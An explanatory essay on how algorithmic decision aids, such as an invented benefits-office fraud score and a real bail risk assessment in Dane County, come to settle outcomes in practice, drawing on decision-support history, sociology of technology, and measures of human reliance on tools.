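# How AI tools meant to support decisions come to make them

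## What a decision aid is, and what it means for its role to change

A decision aid is a computer program whose output informs a person, who then makes the decision. This arrangement is usually called *decision support*. Hospitals use such programs to flag patients who may be getting worse, insurers to estimate what a claim should cost, and police forces to rank people or places by risk. A program's role can change when staff begin to treat its output as the decision, or use it to answer a question its makers never had in mind, even while every document about the program still describes it as an aid.

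An imaginary benefits office buys a program that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. In the contract, the vendor describes the score as a means "to assist caseworkers" in deciding whether to suspend a payment. For the first few months, caseworkers treat a high score as a reason to open the file. They call the claimant, compare bank statements with the declared income, and often let the payment continue. Two years later, the office suspends payment on every claim that scores above 80. A caseworker still presses the button and signs the letter, but nobody opens the file unless the claimant complains. The wording of the contract and user guide has not changed, and no manager ordered the new practice.

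The *assigned role* of a tool is the purpose given in its documents, which here is to assist. Its *role in use* is what its output does in practice. A *change of role* is a lasting gap between the two. *Decision authority* is the power to settle the outcome of a case. On paper the caseworker has always held it, but by the second year the staff work in a way that lets a score above 80 determine the outcome. *Accountability* is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. It has stayed where it was, since the caseworker's name is still on the letter and the office still has to answer the appeal.

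In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right on paper to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this distinction to commercial AI systems. He argues that when a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them, it can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off, which separates accountability from control. This fairly describes the benefits office in its second year. The argument is theoretical, though. Park's experiments test how much language models change their recommendations when the context changes, but not how often managers follow those recommendations.

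### The documents that assign a role

Several documents can define what a tool is for, and different people write them. The maker's intended-purpose statement briefly states what the product should do, for whom, and who should use it. In regulated fields such as medical devices, the maker writes this statement with the regulator in mind, and it has legal effects. The maker also writes the user guide, for the people who run the software. Developers of AI models also publish model cards, which summarise what a model can do, how they tested it and which uses they advise against. Their system cards are longer reports on a whole product and its safety tests. Researchers and auditors read both kinds of card more than caseworkers do. Lawyers and purchasing staff negotiate the contract. In a usage policy, a vendor sets out what customers may do with a product, or an employer sets out what staff may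 do with it. If a chat assistant is sold for no single task, its usage policy may be the closest thing it has to an assigned role.

These documents can conflict. The vendor of the fraud score wrote "assist" in the contract, but suppose the office's business case for buying it counted on savings from needing fewer caseworkers. The office would save that money only if caseworkers opened fewer files. The score would then have had two assigned roles from the first day, and the one in the contract would have been less likely to affect budgets.

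The documents also don't reach everyone. In the invented office, the head of purchasing read the contract and the project team read the guide. A caseworker who joined in the second year has read neither, because she learned the job from the colleague at the next desk. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes this as normal in organisations. Management's rules only partly enter everyday practice, which rests more on conventions, the recurring patterns of behaviour that a group expects its members to follow. These conventions develop gradually. Workers who make a technology their own also go beyond what its designers intended. In Herrmann's view, some of these departures lead to improvements. He draws these points from earlier research on organisations, without new measurements of his own.

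It also matters who controls each part of a tool. Park divides control over a vendor's language model into three levels: the vendor trains the model, the organisation sets up the prompts and workflow, and the user asks the questions and applies judgement. Control over the fraud score had similar levels. The vendor built the formula, the office set the threshold at 80, and the caseworker chose whether to open the file. The vendor wrote "assist", but every change to the score's role came from the office and the caseworker.

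### Where the term "decision support" comes from

The idea of supporting decisions with a computer began as a complaint about how companies used the many computers they had bought between 1955 and 1970. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) argued that these systems had done little to change how managers made decisions and that almost all the effort had gone into routine operations. To explain this, the two MIT researchers asked how far a decision can be reduced to rules.

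Gorry and Scott Morton borrowed their analysis from Herbert Simon, who divided a decision into three phases: *intelligence* (noticing that something needs deciding), *design* (working out possible responses) and *choice* (picking one). A decision is structured if somebody can write rules for all three. Reordering stock is the standard example. Stock falling below a set level triggers the decision, a formula gives the quantity to order, and the computer can place the order. Buying another company is unstructured. Semi-structured decisions, where one or two of the phases have no rules, fall in between. Gorry and Scott Morton saw the greatest potential for interactive systems in these decisions, with the computer doing the part that has rules and the manager doing the rest.

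In their working paper of February 1971 they called these "management decision systems", and in the version published that autumn "decision support systems". *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)* credits the second phrase to Peter Keen and dates it to the late 1970s, several years too late. Keen did help to define the field, and he and Scott Morton published a book on it, *Decision Support Systems*, in 1978. Jarvis's survey of the literature for the US Army, also called *Decision Support Systems*, quotes their definition: computers should assist managers in semi-structured tasks, support their judgement without replacing it, and improve the effectiveness of decisions more than their efficiency. An office that values its fraud score mainly because staff can close more claims in a day is therefore not using it as decision support in the 1978 sense, whatever the contract calls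 the product.

Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, called the difference between making decisions and supporting them "a key concept". He listed decisions that companies had already handed to computers, including refinery scheduling and customer credit checks. He observed that a program that replaces a person has to be complete, while a support system does not, because the manager or clerk is still there and can override it. The best reason to care about a change of role is that builders may leave things out of an aid because somebody else will supply them. The fraud score contains nothing about the claimant whose employer filed the wrong tax form, and in the first months it did not need to, since the caseworker would find out on the phone. Once caseworkers stop phoning, the office is relying on the score to be complete, though the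 vendor never tried to make it so.

The founders of decision support expected computers to take over decisions. Gorry and Scott Morton drew a line between structured and unstructured decisions and wrote that it "is moving down over time". Reordering stock had once occupied a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better, on average, for standard items. They thought that building support systems would speed the movement, because the work makes people study how they decide. They also thought managers had nothing to fear, because for every problem solved there would be ten more. Transferring authority from person to program is therefore consistent with the tradition, but in their account analysts must first model the decision and find rules that cover it. In the benefits office, the decision passed to the program although nobody had shown that the rules were good enough.

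*Decision Support Systems*, a 1982 working paper by Ginzberg and Stohr, defines such systems as ones for situations where full automation is either "not possible or not desirable". These are different reasons for keeping a person involved. If a benefits office uses a score to help decide claims, a better score weakens the first reason, but not the second if the office wanted a caseworker to hear claimants out before their rent money stopped. The paper also reports a 1980 definition by Keen, in which user, builder and system all influence one another and the pattern of use evolves. On that view, it is normal for the use of an aid to change, so it makes sense to establish whether its role has changed before judging the change.

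The word "support" has a different history in medicine. Miller (2009), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, dates the start of his group's diagnostic project to 1971. INTERNIST-1 was an early program from a period of high hopes for artificial intelligence in the clinic, but doctors did not widely adopt programs of its kind. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, came to believe that the early developers' ambitious idea of the program's role was partly to blame. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the program receives a case and pronounces on it. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* recounts that the designers made the successor, Quick Medical Reference, more interactive and put it under the user's control. The explanation is two developers' judgement of their own field, not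 the result of a test. The case still contrasts usefully with the benefits office, because the makers reduced the program's role on purpose and said so in print.

In both histories, "support" describes what the builders intended. Scott Morton assumed that the person *could* override the system, but the definition did not cover how often people would do so.

### How much authority a tool can have

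Between advising and deciding there are many intermediate arrangements. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of them in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000. In paraphrase, its ten steps are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
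3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out the recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if the program itself determines that it should.
10. It acts without any reference to the person.

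The same program can be at different steps in different offices. Suppose a coastal office and a city office buy the same fraud score under the same contract. In the coastal office, a high score shows the caseworker a recommendation to suspend, and nothing happens until she investigates the claim and acts on it herself, which is step 4. In the city office, the technical staff have connected the score to the payment system, so a flagged payment stops after five working days unless a caseworker objects, which is step 6. An auditor who read only the vendor's documents would not see this difference.

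The person using the tool also matters. Ginzberg and Stohr report Moore and Chang's argument that a problem is structured or unstructured only in relation to a particular decision maker. A former fraud investigator may see a score of 85 as one clue among several. A temporary worker in his second week has no other clues and no method for finding any, so he can do little except agree with the score.

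Authority can also vary within a single task. Scott Morton imagined a computer that supports a chess player by drawing on a store of great past moves in the opening, only pointing out obvious moves and pitfalls in the middle game, and taking over the play in the endgame. Parasuraman and his colleagues made a similar point more formally by separating four functions (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and allowing each its own level of automation. The fraud program was highly automated in the first two functions from the start, since it matched the records and computed the score by itself, but its role in selecting the decision changed over two years.

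The steps of the scale describe who has to act and when, but not whether the person with the power to refuse ever considers refusing. The original benefits office is at step 5 because a caseworker must press a button before a payment stops. If she presses it for every claim above 80 without opening the file, her approval has become a formality and the office works much as it would at step 7.

### What counts as a change of role

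A tool's role can change in two ways. It may gain more authority over the task it was bought for, as the fraud score did, or people may use its output for a new task. For example, the housing department might use the fraud scores to rank applicants for social housing, or a manager might average the scores of the claims each caseworker has approved and treat the average as a measure of how strict she is. Sociologists call a system's gradual spread beyond its original purpose *function creep*.

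The two forms damage different safeguards. Suppose that in the vendor's tests, 70 of every 100 claims scoring above 80 turn out to be fraudulent. In the first months, the caseworkers open all 100 files and clear 25 of the 30 honest claimants, so 5 people wrongly lose money. In the second year, all 30 lose money. The score is as accurate as before and the vendor's tests still apply, but the office has lost the caseworkers' check. In the housing department, the 70 in 100 figure doesn't apply, because nobody has tested whether a fraud score predicts anything about a tenant. Weighing each score carefully does not fix that. The two forms can also combine, if housing officers start to reject everyone who scores above 80.

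Systems designed to decide automatically fall outside the definition. Scott Morton's credit checks may have been harsh or wrong, but they were built and used to make decisions, so there was no gap between their intended and actual roles. The benefits office could therefore close its own gap either by going back to opening files or by rewriting its contract and procedures to state that a score above 80 stops a payment. Rewriting them would not in itself make any claimant better off, but it would oblige someone to defend the rule openly.

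A single careless use doesn't change a tool's role either. A caseworker who stops one payment on the score alone has made a mistake, perhaps through *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The role changes only if the gap lasts, though no particular number of weeks marks the point. Herrmann's notion of a convention offers a workable test, which is whose behaviour needs explaining to colleagues. In the first months, a caseworker who suspended a claim without opening the file would have had to explain this to her supervisor. By the second year, a caseworker has to give a reason for letting a claim with a score of 85 go through.

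## How sociologists explain use that departs from design

In the imaginary benefits office, staff came to treat a fraud score as the decision although nobody had told them to. Sociologists have studied such departures since the 1980s, mostly in technologies that don't involve AI, such as bicycles, solar lamps, hospital scanners and meeting software. They have produced at least five accounts of who changes a tool's role and when. The account a manager accepts affects the remedy, since one who blames the caseworkers will retrain them, while one who blames the screen layout will ask the vendor to change it.

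### One machine, several meanings

In the 1880s, young men rode the high-wheeled bicycle, or penny-farthing, for sport. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel went faster at the same pedalling rate. Women and older men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars when it hit a stone. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) traced how these views led to different bicycles. Builders enlarged the front wheel for the sportsmen, and on one model of 1892 it reached 56 inches. For people who feared a fall, they lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back.

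Pinch and Bijker call this openness *interpretive flexibility*. It ends in what they call closure, when the groups concerned stop seeing a problem, even if the problem is still there. An advertisement for one bicycle, the Facile, promised "almost absolute safety", though engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. Pinch and Bijker class the advertisement as an attempt at rhetorical closure.

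Racers and the public accepted the air tyre as a way to go fast, although Dunlop and his supporters had offered it as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't think vibration was a problem, most engineers considered the tyre a monstrosity, and messenger boys laughed at it. Spectators laughed too when it first appeared on a racing bicycle, until it outpaced every rival. Before long no serious racer used anything else. Nobody had persuaded the racers or the public about vibration. Pinch and Bijker add that this outcome was not inevitable, since a race track is a poor guide to ordinary roads.

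The fraud score could have followed the same course. The vendor offered it to show which files deserve a closer look, and experienced caseworkers may have felt they needed no help with that. If a backlog then built up, supervisors could have welcomed the score as a solution to a different problem, getting through the week's claims. Rhetorical closure is also easy to imagine. Whenever a lawyer asked about fairness, the office could reply that a caseworker makes every decision, and that would end the conversation even if nobody was opening the files.

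Pinch and Bijker also describe a way to measure how far a reading has settled. They take it from Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who noticed that scientists drop qualifications as a claim gains acceptance, so that "the experiments claim to show X" becomes "the experiments show X" and then "X exists". An auditor could look for the same change in case notes, from "score 85, possible undeclared income, to check" to "undeclared income". Pinch and Bijker warn that people also write differently in different kinds of document, so the auditor would have to compare documents of the same kind.

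### What designers expect and what users make of it

The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich traced a tool's role to its design. She argued in 1992 that designers have to guess who will use an object, what those people can do and what they want, and that they build this guess into the object. She called the result a *script*. Orlikowski (2000), in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, quotes her remark that designers "define actors with specific tastes, competences, motives, aspirations, political prejudices".

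One of Akrich's examples is a solar lighting kit that a French government agency promoted for use in developing countries. The designers wanted it to work under all circumstances, so they made it hard to tamper with. They chose non-standard plugs and sealed batteries, fixed the length of the wires, and put the only switch on the lamp itself. Akrich found that people in Africa could not fit the kit to rooms of different sizes or buy a new lamp outside the capital, and the switch was usually out of reach. The contractor also forbade them to call a local electrician. These choices had all made sense to the designers, whose clients were the agency and the receiving government, but the households that needed the light had no say in them.

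Users can also create roles for themselves that the designers did not plan. In Senegal, Akrich found village youth groups that had received small generators from the administration and rented them out to neighbours, who paid for their own fuel. The fuel tank made renting easier because it gave everyone a simple measure of what each use had cost.

On this view, there may have been no drift in the benefits office. If the vendor's programmers put the score and the "suspend" button on the first screen and the bank statements four clicks away, they designed the tool for someone who approves, even while the vendor's lawyers described someone who investigates. Akrich's method is to look for the moment when the real user differs from the one the designers imagined. She did not see that the plugs mattered until she left Paris, and an auditor who studies the score only at the vendor's demonstration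 could make the same mistake.

Other researchers compared use with the intentions that designers state openly. They studied group decision support systems, programs that help people in a meeting list ideas, rank them and vote. DeSanctis and Poole (1994), in *Capturing the Complexity in Advanced Technology Use*, distinguished the features of such a system, such as its voting procedure, from its *spirit*, the general intent behind them. Users *appropriate* the features by actively choosing how to use them. They may, for example, combine a feature with something else or replace it with another. An appropriation is faithful if it is in line with the spirit and unfaithful if it departs from it, though "unfaithful" implies no blame.

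AURA Lab's *Adaptive Structuration Theory* gives an invented example of a department that buys a system to collect everyone's views anonymously, so that ideas are judged on their merits. One team uses the anonymity to raise concerns frankly. Another uses the ranking tool to rubber-stamp the option its manager already prefers. In the second team, the manager has gained authority over the decision, not the software, and can now present a personal preference as the result of a procedure. An investigator who finds people deferring to a tool therefore has to check whether a person chose the answer.

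DeSanctis, Poole and colleagues count more than 80 publications behind this account, from a 20-year programme at Minnesota. But these studies concern groups whose members can see how the others use the software, not a caseworker alone with a file. The idea of a spirit is also hard to apply when documents conflict, as the invented office's contract and business case did. Suspending every claim above 80 is unfaithful to the contract but faithful to the business case. Later researchers adopted the idea of appropriation much more readily than the idea of spirit.

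### The same tool in different workplaces

In the 1980s, two hospitals acquired identical CT scanners, X-ray machines that use a computer to build up cross-sections of the body. The podcast Talking About Organizations describes how the sociologist Stephen Barley followed the working relations between established radiologists and young technologists at both hospitals. The radiologists had the medical standing, but the technologists brought new computer-based skills. Barley recorded cooperation, conflict and reconciliation between them. He reported in 1986 that the two departments went through similar processes but ended up with different forms of organisation.

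Barley concluded that a new machine gives people an occasion to renegotiate their roles, and that the outcome depends on how they deal with each other. Later researchers turned his observations into a simulation and found that a hospital was likely to benefit soonest if doctors and technologists had balanced expertise in running the scanner. Two departments are a small sample and can differ in ways that no observer notices, but the general pattern has other support. In *Same technology, different outcome?*, a re-analysis of Barley's study, Hunter (2010) notes that several other researchers have found very different consequences from the same technology in highly similar settings.

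Barley's account suggests examining the first conversations about the score in the benefits office. Caseworkers might, for example, bring puzzling cases to an analyst who helped install the scoring system. If she regularly explains why a score of 85 must be right, they learn to treat her as the expert and themselves as her clients. But if they regularly show her claimants whose scores make no sense, she learns to consult them first. Either habit could form within weeks and continue after everyone involved has left.

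Orlikowski objects to the idea, which she traces to the work on social construction, that a technology becomes stable once its development is over, because people go on changing tools and their ideas about them long afterwards. She also objects to the claim, which she made herself in 1992, that designers build social rules into a machine. Her reason comes from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who held that rules and resources exist only in what people do. An unopened program on a hard drive has properties, such as menus and stored data, but it organises nobody's work until people use it regularly. What it organises then depends on how they use it.

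She calls the resulting pattern a *technology-in-practice*, meaning the rules and resources that people renew each time they work with a tool in their usual way. Habits shape what the tool is for in a given office, and this in turn shapes the next day's habits. She applies the idea to studies of one groupware program (software for sharing documents and messages) in different organisations. As an everyday example, she guesses that most people use at most a quarter of the functions in their office software, so two colleagues with the same spreadsheet program may be working with quite different tools.

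By her account, the role of the score in the benefits office changed through repeated use rather than on a single date. Each time a caseworker suspends a payment without opening the file, she keeps the practice going, and newcomers learn it by watching her. Because the practice depends on this repetition, it is more fragile than it looks. If the score were unavailable for a fortnight and staff had to telephone claimants again, some might continue to do so after it came back.

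### What evidence would separate the accounts

All five accounts could be partly right about one office, but they lead an investigator to expect different things.

| Account | Who changes the role, and when | Evidence that would favour it in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Pinch and Bijker | Groups with different interests, until they accept one reading | Early minutes describe the score in several ways, later ones in a single way |
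| Akrich | Designers before delivery, then users who rewrite their part | Caseworkers skip files from the first week, and open more after a change of layout |
| Barley | Occupations, in early dealings over who knows what | Offices with the same screen diverge according to the experience of their first staff |
| DeSanctis and Poole | Teams, as they take up each feature | Teams differ in how they understand the purpose of the score, and use it accordingly |
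| Orlikowski | Everybody who uses the tool, for as long as they use it | Practice shifts after an outage or a change of staff, with no new software or rules |

The most useful record would be a weekly log of how many flagged files caseworkers opened. If they opened 10 in every 100 from the start, the score never worked as an aid in this office, and the screen's layout is an obvious possible explanation. If they opened 95 in every 100 in the first month but only 10 two years later, and the screen had not changed, its layout cannot be the whole explanation. A sudden fall in one team after its senior caseworker retired would favour Barley's or Orlikowski's explanation.

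Appropriation and technology-in-practice are harder to separate, because both predict differences between teams that share a tool. An office could run a small experiment, sending half of its teams a clear statement that the score is only a reason to look into a case and giving the other teams an hour a day for telephone calls. If the statement alone brought caseworkers back to the files, their understanding of the score's purpose must have been guiding them. If only the free hour did, their routine and the time available mattered more.

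### New purposes and function creep

These studies also show that people often find new purposes for old tools, and often with everyone's approval. Orlikowski points out that the World Wide Web began in 1989 as a system for sharing research among European physicists, and that nobody foresaw how people would use it. It would be strange to call online shopping function creep. Calling a new use "function creep" rather than "innovation" implies that something is wrong with it, so the two should differ in more than whether the speaker approves.

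When the air tyre changed from a cure for vibration into a means of speed, public races tested it for the new purpose. People who cared about speed could watch and judge for themselves, and a cyclist who disliked the result could buy something else. Applicants for social housing have no such protection when officials rank them by untested fraud scores. They don't know about the ranking, and they can't take their application to a different department. A tool's purpose may also change in steps so small that none needs approval. A housing officer might look up one score out of curiosity, then her team might add a column of scores to its spreadsheet, and a year later the team might be using that column to order the list.

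A new use of a tool is easier to defend if somebody has checked that the tool works for it and if the people it affects can find out and object. Both conditions can be met whether or not the designers thought of the use. People need to be able to find out and object even when the tool works, because a score that predicted rent arrears quite well would still be wrong about some applicants, and they could not correct a mistake they had never heard about.

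### Why the tool so often gains authority

All five accounts share a weakness. They explain why people use a tool in different ways, but the puzzle in the benefits office is why use moved in one direction. This focus on variation is partly deliberate. In *Theoretical Frameworks*, Contractor and Seibold require a theory in this field to explain how similar groups with identical tasks come to use the same technology differently.

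If the caseworkers had instead begun ignoring the score within a month, Pinch and Bijker could say that the staff had come to agree it was a nuisance, Akrich that they had refused the role its designers had given them, and Orlikowski that it had no place in their daily routine. Each explanation would sound as plausible as the one for the opposite outcome, so none of them gives a reason to expect one outcome over the other.

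One answer is that tools have no general tendency to gain authority. Published cases may exaggerate how often this happens, because a score that costs innocent people their income leads to lawsuits and inquiries, while one that everyone ignores mostly leads to a cancelled contract. The founding studies cannot resolve the question, because none of them followed a tool that recommends what to do about a particular person.

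The more common reply accepts that use departs from design in a particular direction and looks for the cause in the technology's surroundings. Pinch and Bijker had allowed for this in the last stage of their programme, which was to connect the content of a technology to its wider social and political setting. In 1984 they admitted that nobody had yet made this connection for science, and for technology they could only suggest how it might be done. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a critique of their approach, turns to organisational sociology and political economy for concepts that would help to make it.

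Ahmed et al. (2014) studied the 1930s reception of the recumbent, a later bicycle that the rider pedals while leaning back. They argue that interpretive flexibility failed, partly because of one dominant participant, a "super actor". The different groups never got to work out among themselves what the machine was for. In a benefits office, a finance director who has already removed ten salaries from next year's budget could have a similar effect on any discussion of what the score means.

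Workload has the same effect. If opening a file takes 45 minutes and a caseworker receives 40 flagged claims a week, she needs 30 hours for them. At 80 claims she needs 60 hours, which she doesn't have, however she interprets the score. Workload explains why she stops opening files, but not why she then suspends the payments, since approving them all would clear the queue just as fast. The reason may be that her colleagues read a high score as probable fraud, or that the vendor placed the "suspend" button beside the score. Sociologists' accounts include these influences, which an explanation based on incentives alone leaves out.

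Professional standing affects who can resist the tool's score. A former fraud investigator who overrules it can rely on her reputation if the claim turns out to be false, but a temporary worker has no such reputation. The tool will therefore probably gain more authority among junior staff, and perhaps very little among people whose expertise their colleagues don't question.

With these additions, the reply partly meets the objection. It predicts that a tool will have more authority where following it saves work, where managers have already spent the savings, and where staff have little standing of their own, and less authority where these conditions are reversed. If every high score obliged a caseworker to complete a six-page referral, for example, a busy office would soon find reasons to distrust high scores. The direction of change then depends on the workplace and has no necessary connection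 with the tool, so a researcher who knows only the score's accuracy and the terms of its contract has little basis for guessing whether its role will grow or shrink.

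## How to measure whether an aid is deciding

The usual first measure of whether a tool is deciding is the *override rate*, the share of cases in which a person's decision differs from the tool's recommendation. It is easy to calculate from ordinary records, and critics of the Polish system for profiling unemployed people relied on it. But a low override rate does not by itself show that the tool is deciding. A caseworker who agrees with a fraud score on 97 claims in 100 may be following it, or those 97 claims may have been easy enough that she would have reached the same answer without it.

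To tell these apart, an investigator needs the *baseline agreement*, the share of cases in which people would have reached the tool's answer without seeing it. Office records don't contain this figure. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes the same gap for judges who see a risk score. When a judge agrees with the recommendation, nobody observes the decision the judge would have made alone.

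### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose the coastal office and the city office, which bought the same fraud score, each handle 1,000 claims. In both, the final decision matches the score's recommendation in 970. Suppose we also know what the caseworkers would have decided without the score.

| | Coastal office | City office |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staff alone would have agreed with the score | 900 | 600 |
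| Contested claims | 100 | 400 |
| Contested claims that moved to the score | 70 | 370 |
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Switch fraction | 70% | 92.5% |

A case is contested if the person would have disagreed with the tool when deciding alone. The *switch fraction* is the share of contested cases in which the final decision follows the tool. It equals (F − B) / (1 − B), where B is the baseline agreement rate and F is the final agreement rate. The switch fraction is 0.07 / 0.10, or 70%, for the coastal office and 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, for the city office, although both would report an override rate of 3%.

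The formula gives a minimum for the switch fraction because it assumes that nobody moves away from the tool. That is, it assumes that no caseworker who would have agreed with the score on her own decides against it after seeing it. Someone who distrusts the score might do that. If coastal staff moved away from the score in 20 claims, they must have moved towards it in 90 contested claims to bring the total back to 970, and the switch fraction would be 90%.

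The score changed 70 outcomes in the coastal office and 370 in the city office. Coastal caseworkers switch to the score's recommendation in most disagreements, but they have few disagreements. An auditor can use the switch fraction to see how staff behave and the count of changed outcomes to see how many claimants the score affects. Neither number shows whether the changes were bad. If most of the 370 changes corrected a caseworker's mistake, the city's claimants are better off, even though their caseworkers are hardly deciding.

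### What researchers count

In a laboratory, researchers can ask people for an answer, show them the advice, ask again and count how often they switch. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) takes the decisions where people first disagreed with the system and calculates the share they switched to match it. The paper also reports an "agreement fraction", the share of all decisions that match the system. It is worth checking what "agreement" means in each study, because *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) uses the term for a measure of predictions people make before they see the recommendation. In the city office, agreement is 60% before people see the score and 97% in their final decisions.

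If the advice is a number, people can move part of the way towards it. The *weight of advice* measures how far:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an insurance adjuster estimates a repair at $4,000, the program estimates $6,000, and she settles on $5,500. She has moved $1,500 of the $2,000 between them, so she gave the program's advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. The measure is undefined if she and the program start with the same figure, and erratic if they start close together. An average can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from adjusters who all meet the program halfway or from a team in which half adopt its figure and half ignore it. The program is setting some adjusters' estimates only in the second team. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025)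 connects such measures with older research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the suggestion.

*Causal influence* is the chance of a given decision when the tool recommends it, minus the chance when the tool recommends against it, for the same cases. If caseworkers would suspend 60 of 100 claims when shown a high score and 20 of the same 100 when shown a low one, the causal influence is 40 percentage points. It is 0 if caseworkers ignore the score and 100 if they always follow it. The comparison has to use the same cases because claims with high scores usually look worse on paper too, so caseworkers would suspend more of them even without seeing a score. A real claim gets only one score, so an investigator has to estimate what caseworkers would have decided under the other.

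All these measures depend on people looking at the tool. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, distinguish reliance, the rate at which people replace their own initial judgement with the tool's, from adoption, the choice to consult the tool regularly. A switch fraction of 90% among the five caseworkers who open the score screen is little evidence of how the whole office makes decisions if forty others never open it.

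The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) criticizes both the agreement fraction and the switch fraction because neither agreeing with an aid nor switching to its advice is good or bad in itself. Many researchers therefore also report over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is not following correct advice. Measuring either requires knowing the right answer, which a benefits office often learns months later or never.

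### Recovering the missing baseline

The most direct method is to record a judgement before showing the advice. The caseworker opens the file, writes "pay" or "suspend", sees the score and then makes the final decision. This shows which decisions moved towards the advice and which moved away, so there is no need to assume that none moved away. Most offices show the score from the start, which leaves no switch to count. But the method also changes what it measures. In the benefits office's second year, staff had stopped opening files, and an instruction to write down a judgement first would bring that step back. The office would then look more independent during the study than it normally is. Some caseworkers might also defend their first answer because they had written it down.

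Randomly withholding the score leaves the office's routine largely unchanged. The computer scores every claim, but caseworkers see the score for only a randomly chosen half. Agreement with the score in the hidden half estimates the baseline. Comparing the halves gives an average effect, so it can't identify which decisions the score changed, and shifts towards and away from the score partly cancel out. Caseworkers may also learn the formula's patterns from the scores they see and apply them to the other claims, which would shrink the measured difference.

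Some offices have a usable comparison in their old records. If a program flags every claim above 80, claims scoring 79 and 81 should be almost alike apart from the flag. Suppose caseworkers suspended 20% of the first group and 70% of the second. The difference of 50 percentage points estimates the flag's effect on claims near the cut-off, but not on those scoring 30 or 98. The comparison fails if something else also changes at 80, such as the team that handles the claim, or if somebody can change a score to move it across the cut-off. It also misses any gradual influence of the score itself, since a caseworker who can see the number may worry more at 79 than at 60. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) note in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that earlier studies of court algorithms used such thresholds, and also staggered roll-outs, in which some places receive a tool before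 others. In a roll-out, researchers have to assume that the early and late places would otherwise have changed in the same way. Child-welfare agencies have also provided natural experiments.

To test whether people follow a tool when they shouldn't, researchers attach wrong recommendations to some files with known answers and count how many people accept them. Because the advice is wrong, agreement can't mean that the person and the tool were both right. Some people would have made the same mistake unaided, so the test also needs their answers from before they saw the advice, or a comparison group that gets none. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes the cases where the user first disagreed with an AI that was wrong, and defines over-reliance as the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer. The AI assistants in its experiments were right 71% or 64% of the time. People who see a wrong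 answer in about a third of problems may become more suspicious than a caseworker who seldom sees the program make a mistake. An office can't attach false fraud scores to real claimants, so it has to use test files, which experienced staff may recognise.

### The bail experiment in Dane County

Random withholding has been tested at length in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin. People held there after an arrest soon appear before a commissioner, a judicial officer whom the researchers usually call the judge. The judge either grants a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or sets cash bail, which the person must deposit for release. In 2017 the county introduced the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime.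 A local formula turns these scores and other considerations into a recommendation. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) stress that the recommendation was not binding and that the judge always made the decision.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design and the first results. A court clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting history only if the case number was even. Staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers knew what the tool recommended even when the judge did not. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew the pending numbers. In both groups the judge had a police officer's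 sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

Assignment ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. The first analysis covers 1,891 people arrested in the first 12 months, counting only the first hearing for each. Ben-Michael and colleagues published the counts behind this table, from a slightly updated version of the data:

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
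|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

Agreement rose by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect plausibly lies between 2 and 10 points. The judge overrode about one recommendation in four with the printout, but would have disagreed with 30.1% without it, so the override rate alone overstates the judge's independence from the printout. The two-office formula gives a switch fraction of about 19%, or one contested case in five. Given the uncertainty in the 5.6 points, anything from 6% to 32% is plausible. Even the top of that range is far below the 70% in the imaginary coastal office.

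The counts also show that a simple comparison can badly overstate causal influence. When judges saw the printout, cash bail was 40 percentage points more common in cases where the tool recommended it than in cases where it did not. Without the printout, the gap was 28 points, presumably because the facts that raise the score also worry judges who haven't seen it. Seeing the recommendation therefore widened the gap by about 12 points. That would be the causal influence if each recommendation had the same effect on both groups of cases. The experiment could not test this assumption because it randomised whether judges saw the recommendation, not what the tool recommended.

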